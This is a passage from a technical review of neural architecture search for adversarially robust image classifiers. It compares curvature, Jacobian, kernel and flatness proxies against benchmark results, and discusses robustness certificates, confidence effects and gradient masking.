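| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 (jacov) |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 (snip) |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 (jacov) |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.002 (jacov) |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 (snip) |

One proxy predicted clean accuracy fairly well, but no single proxy predicted accuracy under attack nearly as well as the full set did. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than using the average accuracy for every design. Jacov may still contain some information about PGD accuracy, because a forest with one noisy input tends to fit the noise, and a simpler predictor might have done better.

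λmax did not stand out. It was never the most important proxy for CIFAR-10, whether the forest predicted clean accuracy, accuracy under one of the four attacks, or both together. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that proxies based on the Jacobian generally contributed most, and their written analysis gives λmax no particular role. They also had λmax for CIFAR-10 only. On the other two datasets, forests reached an R² of 0.69 and 0.84 under PGD, higher than the 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The datasets differ in other ways, but the absence of curvature measurements evidently did not prevent good predictions.

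Lukasik and colleagues warn that importance scores can be misleading when proxies overlap. If λmax and the Jacobian norm contain nearly the same information, the forest can use either, and both may look less important than they are. The proxies overlap a great deal. When Lukasik and colleagues removed the most important one, R² stayed at 0.92 for predicting clean and FGSM accuracy together, and fell only from 0.81 to 0.79 for clean and PGD accuracy. A low rank for λmax therefore suggests that it adds little to the other proxies, but is weaker evidence that it is uninformative by itself.

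The forest's inputs are zero-cost, but the method as a whole is not, because fitting it required the robust accuracy of about 5,170 designs, all of which had to be trained and attacked first. Its R² shows how much information the 15 proxies contain together, and a search with only a few dozen trained examples would extract less of it.

### The test on 223 adversarially trained networks

To avoid near-zero accuracy, Feng and colleagues built Tiny-RobustBench, a set of 223 DARTS designs, each adversarially trained for 105 epochs with seven-step PGD at 8/255. They ranked the designs with their own score and seven existing proxies, all computed before training.

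Across 223 networks, their score had the highest tau, 0.33, and the next highest was 0.23. The share of pairs that a proxy orders correctly is (1 + τ)/2, so the score ordered 66.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A signal that is right two times out of three can still be useful, because a search can score many designs and keep only the best. The last column of the next table gives the number of random designs that someone would have to train and attack, keeping the most robust, to do as well on average as a search that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs. It assumes that scores and robust accuracies follow a joint normal distribution.

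| Proxy | Tau | Pairs in the right order | Equivalent number of trained designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next highest existing proxy | 0.23 | 61.5% | 5 |
| Kernel term alone, sign reversed | 0.29 | 64.5% | 8 |
| Feng and colleagues' score | 0.33 | 66.5% | 11 |

Adversarially training 11 designs for 200 epochs takes 880 million gradient computations, so the score saves a lot of compute. But on the same assumptions, the top-scoring design would on average be only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in robustness, compared with 3.2 for the most robust of the 1,000. The 1.6 figure may be too high, because a proxy's errors can be worst among its highest scores, where designs with fading gradients are concentrated.

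The margin over existing proxies is smaller than it appears from the figures 0.33 and 0.23. The kernel term alone, with its sign reversed, comes within 0.04 of the full score, a gap that is hard to distinguish from chance.

When ranking the 223 networks, Feng and colleagues also left out most of the rival signals described above, including CRoZe, the Jacobian norm and parameter count. Parameter count is the most obvious omission because it closely tracked robustness across the twelve DARTS designs that Mok and colleagues examined. Its correlation with robustness would probably be lower among random designs, but it might still exceed the curvature score's.

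### Adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201

Wu and colleagues ran a much larger test, adversarially training all 6,466 designs in their benchmark. They found that kernels computed on attacked images track accuracy after adversarial training better than the kernel computed on clean images does.

The correlations between kernel scores and accuracy also grew as the limit on the final attack increased. Jung and colleagues saw the reverse with curvature and the Jacobian norm on normally trained networks. The two results are not directly comparable because the measurements differ, but the contrast is further evidence that near-zero accuracies caused much of the earlier failure. It also suggests that measuring a network at attacked images may help a proxy, whereas most curvature proxies start from the clean image.

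Wu and colleagues report correlations only for kernels, so they give no tau for λmax, but their benchmark shows which designs different searches choose. The table lists accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The figure for Feng and colleagues' score comes from the later test by Yang, Zhu and colleagues.

| Search method | Signal | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Best design available | – | 48.2% |
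| KNAS | Kernel of attacked images | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | Trace of the kernel | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | Activation patterns | 47.1% |
| Feng and colleagues' score | Curvature and kernel | 47.0% |
| NASI | Bound on training loss from the kernel | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | Curvature penalty in a supernet | 33.0% |

Four of the methods choose designs within about a point of the best, and the one that uses curvature is no better than the other three. NASWOT looks only at which ReLU units are active for different images. Its success is consistent with the high correlation between clean and robust accuracy in this search space, where a method can do well mostly by avoiding weak classifiers. AdvRush's poor result probably reflects the collapse of its supernet more than the quality of curvature as a signal.

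Wu and colleagues ran local search on the clean accuracy of adversarially trained designs, looking up 150 designs per run. The designs it found averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD. Searching on PGD accuracy itself raised the average to 48.1%. In this search space, even measuring robustness directly gained only 0.3 points over measuring clean accuracy, which leaves a curvature proxy very little room to show an advantage.

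### What the rivals find in a larger search space

Feng and colleagues compared the designs that several methods had found in the larger DARTS search space, after adversarially training each design on each dataset. The Tiny-ImageNet column gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD, and the others give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet |
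|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | 2.0M | 44.9% | 25.2% | 6.5% | 24.3% |
| RACL | 3.6M | 48.6% | 22.9% | 9.0% | – |
| CRoZe | 5.5M | 48.1% | 22.8% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Feng and colleagues' score | 3.4M | 50.0% | 30.0% | 10.4% | 15.7% |

The design found with the curvature-based score leads on the first three datasets. Its lead on CIFAR-100 is almost five points, a large margin for this search space. It also has fewer parameters than the designs from RACL and CRoZe, so greater size cannot explain its lead over them. DSRNA's design is much smaller than the rest, which may account for its low accuracy on CIFAR-10.

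Each row reports a single design, except that Feng and colleagues searched for a separate one on ImageNet. DSRNA comes last on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but first on Tiny-ImageNet, so the ranking depends on the dataset. Feng and colleagues took CRoZe's CIFAR-10 result from the original paper and trained its design themselves for the other datasets. The comparison is encouraging for curvature, but it cannot show how well any of the signals would rank a thousand designs.

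### Larger models

The tests discussed so far all involve small convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues applied the Fisher norm to four well-known classifiers, including a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and processes them with attention layers. They averaged both the norm and its reciprocal over CIFAR-10 images. A high average reciprocal should indicate a robust network. The table compares both measures with the success rates of PGD and of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small change that flips the label.

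| Network | Mean Fisher norm | Mean reciprocal | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 125 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The mean Fisher norm orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly for the Carlini–Wagner attack (tau = 0.67) and four for PGD (tau = 0.33). The mean reciprocal orders all six correctly for Carlini–Wagner and five for PGD. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had used a different attack in training, but a measure presented as independent of the attack should still work when the attacks differ. With only four networks, a random ordering would be perfect one time in 24.

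The two averages rank ResNet-18 and the transformer in opposite orders of robustness, although both use the same norms. The mean norm depends mostly on the most sensitive images, and the mean reciprocal depends mostly on the least sensitive. VGG-16's mean reciprocal of 97,686 must come from images where the norm is almost zero, which can happen simply because the network is very confident. Anyone using λmax as a proxy must also choose how to average it over images, and that choice can change the ranking.

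The Fisher norm was also slower to compute than the attacks it might replace. On 500 CIFAR-100 images, it took 3.2 times as long as PGD for a ResNet-18 and 1.3 times as long for the transformer. Zhang and colleagues present it mainly as a way to diagnose why a network is vulnerable, where speed matters less.

Size is a strong competitor to curvature for ranking transformers. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared nine signals on 3,000 transformer designs drawn from three supernets. They measured accuracy on eight ImageNet variants, including corrupted photographs, sketches and synthetic images, but did not run adversarial attacks. The table gives the average tau for five of the signals.

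| Signal | Tau with clean accuracy | Tau with accuracy on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| FLOPs | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| CRoZe | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Snip | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Jacobian-based proxy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On average, parameter count and FLOPs beat all seven of the more elaborate proxies, including two that other groups had designed specifically for transformers. The results vary widely, with standard deviations of about 0.23 for both parameter count and CRoZe, so the lead over CRoZe is uncertain. It is clearer that the Jacobian-based proxy failed.

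These results may not carry over to adversarial attacks. There is some reason to think they could, because Wu and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD at 8/255 had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on 14 of 15 kinds of image corruption. The exception was reduced contrast, where the correlation was −0.57. But Wu and colleagues studied small, adversarially trained convolutional networks, while Ho and colleagues' transformers inherited their weights from normally trained supernets. Ho and colleagues also did not test λmax. Still, parameter count is the first baseline a curvature proxy for transformers would have to beat, and on small convolutional networks it is already a strong one. When Lukasik and colleagues correlated their 15 proxies one at a time with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, parameter count and FLOPs had some of the strongest correlations, alongside jacov and the activation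 patterns behind NASWOT.

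## Does flatness in the weights tell the same story?

Jung and colleagues may have measured the weight Hessian while describing it as the input Hessian. The two are easy to confuse because papers on architecture search often link small Hessian eigenvalues to a "flat minimum", and a flat minimum to resistance to attack, without specifying which Hessian. At a flat minimum, the loss barely rises when the weights change, which is a different property from the loss barely rising when the image changes.

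| Hessian | What changes | What small eigenvalues mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image | The loss bends little as the image changes |
| Weight | The network's weights | The loss bends little as the weights change |
| Architecture | The mixture of operations in a supernet | Discarding the weaker operations should raise the loss little |

### A warning sign for failing searches

Researchers began using the architecture Hessian to detect failing DARTS searches, not to study attacks on images. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* ran DARTS on four reduced versions of its search space and got poor designs from all of them, most full of skip connections. One version offered only a separable convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight operations in its main cell. The supernet's validation error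 kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

The largest eigenvalue of the architecture Hessian tended to rise with the test error of the chosen designs, with a Pearson correlation of 0.867 across 24 designs from one of the reduced spaces. This Hessian is small enough to compute in full, since even the original DARTS space has only 224 architecture parameters (14 edges × 8 operations × 2 kinds of cell).

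Discretisation is the likely reason for the correlation. In the earlier three-operation example, the shares were 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Keeping only the strongest operation moves them to 1, 0 and 0, a squared distance of 0.27. If the supernet sits at a minimum and the curvature stays constant along the way, the loss rises by half the curvature times 0.27. The rise is 0.027 at a curvature of 0.2 and 0.27 at a curvature of 2. Consistent with this, low curvature never came with a large drop in accuracy after discretisation in measurements on supernets.

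The remedy was to stop the search early if the eigenvalue rose too quickly. The rule averages the eigenvalue over five epochs and compares the result with the same average from five epochs earlier. If the earlier average is less than 75% of the current one, the search stops and returns the earlier design. A rise from 0.30 to 0.42 would stop the search, since 0.30/0.42 is 0.71. Early stopping lowered the average test error in all twelve combinations of search space and dataset, for example from 4.66% to 3.05% on CIFAR-10 in the first space.

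Chen and Hsieh (2020), in *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*, tried to prevent the sharpness instead. Their method, SmoothDARTS, perturbs the operation shares A just before each update of the supernet's weights w, so the weights have to work for nearby mixtures too. One version adds random noise δ, drawn evenly between −η and η for each share. Expanding the loss to second order gives

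$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, L(w, A+\delta) \approx L(w,A) + \frac{\eta^2}{6}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_A^2 L\big)$$

The slope term averages to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative. Each entry of δ has a variance of η²/3, so the curvature term averages to η²/6 times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Training on noisy shares therefore penalises curvature without computing the Hessian. The other version uses seven-step PGD to search for the worst δ, which approximately penalises the largest eigenvalue. Both versions did better than an explicit penalty on a finite-difference estimate of the Hessian, and the random version takes about as long as plain DARTS.

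SmoothDARTS uses PGD and the idea of adversarial training, but it perturbs only the operation shares, while AdvRush perturbs the image.

### Good designs from sharp searches

Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, found that a search can end at high curvature and still succeed. They blamed the collapse of DARTS on skip connections, which gain too much weight because they make the supernet easier to train. Their method, NoisyDARTS, adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to the skip connections' outputs to remove this advantage. Over seven random seeds, the largest architecture eigenvalue grew much as it did in DARTS, yet the final designs averaged 97.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.9% for DARTS.

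| Search | Largest architecture eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothDARTS | 0.17 | 97.21% |
| DARTS | 0.34 | 96.96% |
| NoisyDARTS | 0.45 | 97.42% |

The sharpest search found the best design. The three designs are less than half a point apart, which is weak evidence, but the results from the seven seeds are decent evidence that the early-stopping rule can reject good searches. Chu and Zhang argue that an eigenvalue at one point cannot describe the wider neighbourhood. The same objection applies to input curvature measured only at the clean image. Their result is also awkward for their own theory, which uses a Taylor expansion like Chen and Hsieh's to argue that the noise smooths the loss.

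The two findings are compatible if high curvature is a symptom of skip connections taking over. In that case, the eigenvalue would be a useful warning sign for plain DARTS but a poor one for a search that has dealt with skip connections some other way.

In these studies, "robust" means that the search reliably returns an accurate design. They judged their image classifiers by accuracy on ordinary test images. A stable search could still improve adversarial robustness indirectly. On NAS-Bench-201, DARTS found designs with 54.3% clean accuracy, while NoisyDARTS found designs with 93.5%. Clean accuracy in that space correlates closely with robust accuracy after adversarial training.

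### Turning a change of input into a change of weights

The weight Hessian has a more direct connection to attacks. Take a linear layer with one output, weights W = (2, −1) and input x = (3, 4), so the output is 2. An attacker who adds (0.1, −0.1) to the input raises the output to 2.3. Leaving the input alone and adding (0.036, 0.048) to the weights also gives 2.3. In general,

$$W(x+\delta) = (W+\Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

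The size of ΔW is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. If the loss on this input stays low for every weight change up to that size, then no input change of length ‖δ‖ can raise the loss much.

The same rewriting works for the first layer of a deeper network if that layer is fully connected. Let S be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, before any activation function. For one image, the input Hessian is W₁ᵀSW₁, and the Hessian for the first layer's weights is built from S and xxᵀ. For a ReLU network this gives

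$$\lambda_{\max}(\text{input}) \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\;\lambda_{\max}(\text{first-layer weights})$$

where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. So flatness in these weights does limit input curvature, but by an amount that depends on how large the weights are.

Two things weaken the link in practice. An attacker chooses a new δ for every image, whereas researchers usually measure weight flatness on the loss averaged over many images. A weight change that raises the loss on one image may lower it on another, so the average can look flat while single images are easy to attack. Convolutions also apply the same small filter at every position, so changing the filter cannot reproduce every possible change to the pixels.

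For later layers, the attacker's change passes through the earlier part of the network first. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, treat the network as a feature extractor φ followed by one linear layer. An input change of length ‖δ‖ then corresponds to a relative change Δ in the last layer's weights, with

$$\Delta \le \frac{L\,\|\delta\|}{r}$$

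Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor and r is a lower bound on the length of the feature vector. With L = 10 and r = 1, matching an input change of length 0.1 could require a weight change as large as the weights themselves. Flatness in a small region around the weights does not guarantee robustness to such an input change.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove a version for all the weights at once. To cover every input change of length γ, the loss must stay low over a ball of weight changes with radius γ·σ_x/σ_w, where σ_x is the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian with respect to the input and σ_w is the smallest singular value of its Jacobian with respect to the weights. If σ_x were 10 and σ_w were 0.1, the radius would be 100γ.

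### The same function with a different sharpness

A further problem with weight sharpness is that rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged.

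The smallest possible case is y = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), trained on the single input x = 1 with target 1 and loss ½(y − 1)². Any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly.

| w₁ | w₂ | Largest weight eigenvalue | Input curvature | w₂² × curvature in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The three networks give the same output for every input, so they have identical adversarial examples. Yet rescaling their weights can increase the weight eigenvalue, w₁² + w₂², without limit. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in such a two-layer network.

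The original argument challenged the belief that flat minima generalise better to new data, but it applies equally to robustness. Ordinary training does not pick layer scales at random, so flatness may still be comparable between networks trained in the same way. Comparing different architectures is riskier, because they can end up with different layer scales for reasons unrelated to how they respond to an image.

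The last column shows a possible fix, which is to multiply the curvature by the squared weight so that the scale cancels. Relative flatness, discussed below, is based on this idea.

### Do flatter networks resist attacks?

Whether flatness in the weights tracks robustness depends on which loss is measured. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured how much the loss on attacked images rises as the weights of adversarially trained networks change. This robust loss becomes less flat as a network overfits, and training methods that keep it flat generally give the most robust networks. Flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness, according to the same paper. Flatness therefore loses most of its appeal for architecture search, because measuring the robust loss requires running the attack that a proxy is supposed to replace.

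Yoo and Yoon are more optimistic about ordinary training. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of data augmentation (changes to the training images) and measured how far the loss can rise near the final weights. They avoided Hessian eigenvalues because those describe the loss surface at only a single point. The table compares their sharpness measure with accuracy under two PGD attacks, one limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation and the other limiting the change to each pixel value.

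| Training | Sharpness | Accuracy, Euclidean limit | Accuracy, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7.32 | 23.70% | 0.14% |
| AugMix | 7.42 | 29.32% | 0.43% |
| PixMix | 9.19 | 34.76% | 0.54% |
| No added augmentation | 10.28 | 22.33% | 1.52% |
| DeepAugment | 11.13 | 8.93% | 0.00% |
| StyleAug | 19.84 | 8.87% | 0.03% |

Under the Euclidean limit, the flatter network is more accurate in 12 of the 15 pairs. The three exceptions are the pairs formed by the three flattest networks. Under the per-pixel limit, which most of the architecture-search literature uses, every network fails almost completely. The augmentations also change what a network learns from its images, so flatness may not explain the higher accuracy.

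*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) gives evidence that flatter models are not always more robust. It compares adversarial training of one shared model with decentralised training, in which each machine keeps its own copy and averages it with its neighbours' copies. With small perturbation limits and large batches, the decentralised models were flatter and more robust under AutoAttack. With larger limits, they were still more robust, even though they were sometimes sharper. Cao and colleagues found that the shared model had been optimised less well in that setting, and they conclude that flatness matters but is not the only factor.

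### Relative flatness as a guarantee

Walter and colleagues went beyond correlation and tried to derive a robustness certificate, which is a guarantee that no input change within some radius raises the loss by more than a chosen amount. They measure what they call relative sharpness in the last layer:

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_W) = \|W\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

W holds the last layer's weights, H_W is their Hessian and p_j is the predicted probability of class j. The formula needs only one forward pass, so using it as a proxy would take very little compute. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) has since derived a similar expression for convolutional networks, to predict ordinary accuracy.

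To obtain the certificate, Walter and colleagues rewrite the input change as a weight change and expand the loss. At a minimum they drop the slope term, which leaves

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\|\delta\|^2 + \frac{k\,m\,L^6}{24\,r^3}\|\delta\|^3$$

for k classes and m features. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius. They say that they do not intend it as a tight guarantee, and the numbers bear this out. With 10 classes, 512 features, L = 10 and r = 1, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius below 0.0008 even if κ is zero, for images scaled to a length of at most 1.

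Their experiments support a modest version of the claim. On CIFAR-10, test images with lower relative sharpness tended to keep a low loss farther into a small attack. The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100, and the loss did not stay low far enough into an attack to stop an attacker from changing the label.

### The missing slope

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that the certificate is wrong, not just loose. Training minimises the average loss, so the gradients of different examples cancel at the minimum. Each example can still have a large gradient, and dropping the slope term ignores that gradient.

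Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with x = 1, two labelled class 1 and one labelled class 0. A two-class softmax fits them best by giving class 1 a probability of 2/3, which the weights (0, log 2) achieve. Moving one class 1 example from x = 1 to x = 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certificate's upper bound of 0.000011. Under the certificate, changes of up to 0.0299 should raise the loss by no more than 0.0001, but this change is a third as large and raises it by 23 times that amount.

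As with ranking networks by λmax, a valid bound on curvature is not enough without the gradient.

Relative sharpness also depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the last layer uses. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, so the softmax output stays the same, but ‖W‖² changes. In the counterexample, the weights (10, 10.693) make the same predictions as (0, 0.693) but have a κ about 446 times as large. Subtracting the average row of W from every row removes this ambiguity.

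The ambiguity matters if a researcher penalises κ during training. Opazo took five CIFAR-10 ResNets, made a copy of each with identical predictions but a κ 100 times larger, and trained each original and its copy for one step with the penalty included. Afterwards, some predicted probabilities differed between original and copy by 0.99 or more. With the centred version of the penalty, their predictions did not diverge.

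### The repaired bound

Opazo's repair restores the slope and replaces κ with D, the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For a change d in the features,

$$\ell(\phi+d)-\ell(\phi) \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|d\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The curvature along any direction is the variance of the rates at which the class scores rise, as it was for the input Hessian. Those rates span a range of at most D, and a variance cannot exceed a quarter of the squared range. The curvature is therefore at most D²/4 everywhere, and half of that appears in the bound. For a loss tolerance τ, the certified radius is

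$$\rho = \frac{2\tau}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + D^2\tau/2}}$$

This is the distance formula from the two-class analysis of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with τ as the margin and D²/4 in place of λmax. Unlike λmax, D²/4 bounds the curvature at every point in feature space, so the result is a guarantee and needs no quadratic approximation. In the counterexample, the new bound on the loss increase is 0.002316, just above the true value, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.0299 to 0.00043.

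Opazo also checked how much the missing term matters in trained networks, using five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images. Each test moved an image's features along the gradient by a fraction of their length. The ratios are medians.

| Relative change in features | Cases where the loss rose more than the curvature term | Slope term ÷ curvature term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
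| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The slope dominates for small changes, and the curvature term only matches it when the features move by about 1%. By then the repaired bound, though never violated, is 38 times too high. The counterexample refutes the full original certificate, but these percentages do not count its failures, because the comparison leaves out the certificate's cubic term, which can be large in a real network.

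The repaired certificate still covers changes to features, whereas an attacker changes pixels. Dividing the feature radius by the Lipschitz constant L of the feature extractor gives a guaranteed input radius. If two designs both have a feature radius of 0.01 but their constants are 5 and 50, their guaranteed input radii are 0.002 and 0.0002. To rank architectures this way, a search would need a good estimate of L for each one.

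## When can a network look smooth and still be easy to fool?

Low curvature helps a search only if it means an attacker has to change an image a lot to fool the network. But curvature can also be low because the network's predictions are very confident, because its gradients have vanished, or because the loss starts to rise only outside the region where curvature was measured. A search that scores a thousand designs and keeps the one with the best score has a good chance of picking one whose curvature is low for one of these reasons.

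### Confidence flattens the loss

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has the score wᵀx, where w has length 1, and an image is on the correct side of the decision boundary, at a distance of 1 from it. The score is 1, the probability p of the correct class is 0.731, and the curvature of the log loss, p(1−p)‖w‖², is 0.197. Multiplying the score by 10 doesn't move the boundary or change any image's label, so the adversarial examples stay the same. But the curvature drops to 0.0045, because p(1−p) shrinks far more than ‖w‖² grows.

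| Score multiplied by | Probability | Curvature | Curvature ÷ gradient norm | Distance by the quadratic formula | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 | 1.76 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 1 |

Doubling the score raises the curvature, so we can't say whether confidence biases the measurement up or down. The quadratic distance formula accounts for the slope and the margin, but it still overestimates the distance to the boundary 17-fold because it extrapolates from the tiny slope and curvature at the image.

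Walter and colleagues, who proposed the certificate that Opazo later refuted, tried the same rescaling on real networks. They multiplied the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50, then tracked the loss during a weak 25-step attack on CIFAR-10 images. For most images, the loss rose less at larger factors. In one example at a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for most of the attack and then rose sharply. Scaling all the class scores together doesn't change the predicted labels, so the flatter copies were no harder to fool.

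They also state a lemma that scaling up the scores drives a very broad family of sharpness measures to zero. The family is too broad as written, because it includes the weight norm, which grows. The lemma does hold for any measure bounded by a power of the weight norm times a positive power of the Hessian norm, which includes relative sharpness. The input curvature of a ReLU network also goes to zero at almost every image, because multiplying the scores by α multiplies the Jacobian part of the Hessian by α², while the probability part shrinks exponentially.

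This is mainly a problem for trained networks and supernets, where designs can differ in confidence. Untrained networks are mostly unaffected because they all give each class a probability near one in ten.

### Two corrections for confidence

Srinivas and colleagues divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, which removes most of the false flatness. In the two-class linear case the ratio is p‖w‖, which is close to ‖w‖ once the network is confident. Their measurements on CIFAR-100 fit this. A standard network's gradient and Hessian norms differed more than tenfold between training and test images, while its normalised curvature differed by about 2.5%.

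However, the ratio overcorrects. In the table it rises from 0.73 to 10, so the rescaled classifier now looks far more curved than the original. The true distance is the score divided by ‖w‖, and the ratio leaves out the score.

Normalised curvature is designed to ignore how steep the loss is. Srinivas and colleagues measured it at 63.8 for an adversarially trained network and 70.4 for one with a smooth activation function and weight decay. Under a PGD attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.1, the first network was 64.7% accurate and the second 38.0%.

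The other correction is to compare networks at matched confidence. A researcher divides each network's scores by its own constant, chosen so that all the networks have the same average confidence on the same held-out images. This exactly undoes the rescaling in the table. For linear scores at equal p, curvature is proportional to ‖w‖² and distance to 1/‖w‖, so curvature ranks the classifiers correctly.

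One constant per network can only match the average, though. Suppose one network has probabilities of 0.6 and almost 1 on two images, and another has 0.8 on both. If both networks' scores have a slope of 1, the first network's average curvature is 0.12 and the second's is 0.16. The first looks flatter, but one of its images is only 0.41 from the boundary, while both of the second network's are 1.39 away. Comparing the networks image by image would avoid this problem, but it still wouldn't detect bending farther from the images.

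### Gradient masking

A network can also have small gradient differences because its gradients are useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that were claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

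Some of the defences had what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients, meaning gradients that are missing or wrong. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero at almost every image, and any curvature computed from gradients is zero too. The attacker can get around this by running the network forwards as usual but, when computing gradients, treating the rounding step as if it copied its input.

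Gradients can also vanish in very deep computations, which makes the measured curvature small. With a randomised defence, however, two gradients computed with different random draws will usually differ, so a search using a curvature proxy would tend to reject the network.

Overconfidence alone can mask gradients in an otherwise ordinary network. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 defence whose scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to exactly zero in computer arithmetic. The defence kept 79.7% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD on the usual loss, but only 40.2% under the full ensemble. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

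Something similar may have happened when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a normally trained ResNet-50. Ten-step PGD failed on about 25 of 10,000 ImageNet images. The mean gradient norm was 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

A search that rewards small gradient differences could select for gradient masking, because a network with no usable gradient gets a perfect score. Feng and colleagues' proxy gives better scores to designs without skip connections, which may be a mild case of this. Shattered gradients are less likely, because the usual search spaces contain no operations like rounding. The best-known results don't seem to depend on masking, since the designs from AdvRush and from Feng and colleagues both kept about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training.

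High curvature can reveal one kind of gradient masking. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a network may have a small gradient at an image and a much larger one close by, which makes it look robust to anyone who measures only the gradient at the image.

The usual answer to worries about masking is that a strong final test will catch it. One of AutoAttack's losses divides the gap between the two highest class scores by the gap between the first and third. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is 0.5, and it stays the same if all three are multiplied by 10, so large scores alone cannot make the gradient vanish. On one defence that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.4%, while the best of the three gradient-based attacks cut it only to 32.3%.

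That pattern is one of five warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Masking is also likely if one-step attacks beat many-step ones, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, if a larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attacker, or if an attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some images. CURE passed a gradient-free check for masking.

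This reply works for the network that the search returns. But if that network fails the test, the search has already discarded designs that might have passed.

### Between the image and the limit

Even an accurate measurement at the image can miss what happens further away. Suppose an attacker can move the image a distance d of up to 8, in units of 1/255, and compare the losses of two networks along the attacker's path. Network A's loss stays at 0.1 until d = 5, then rises by 0.3 per unit. Network B's loss is 0.1 + 0.004d². With two classes, a network makes a mistake once its loss passes 0.693.

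| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the image | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature at the image | 0 | 0.008 |
| Curvature from a step of 4 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Curvature from a step of 7 | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Loss at the limit | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Outcome | Fooled at d ≈ 7 | Still correct |

A proxy that uses the exact Hessian, or a step too short to reach network A's kink, picks the wrong network. AdvRush's step would reach the kink if the images were scaled from 0 to 1, but not if they were standardised.

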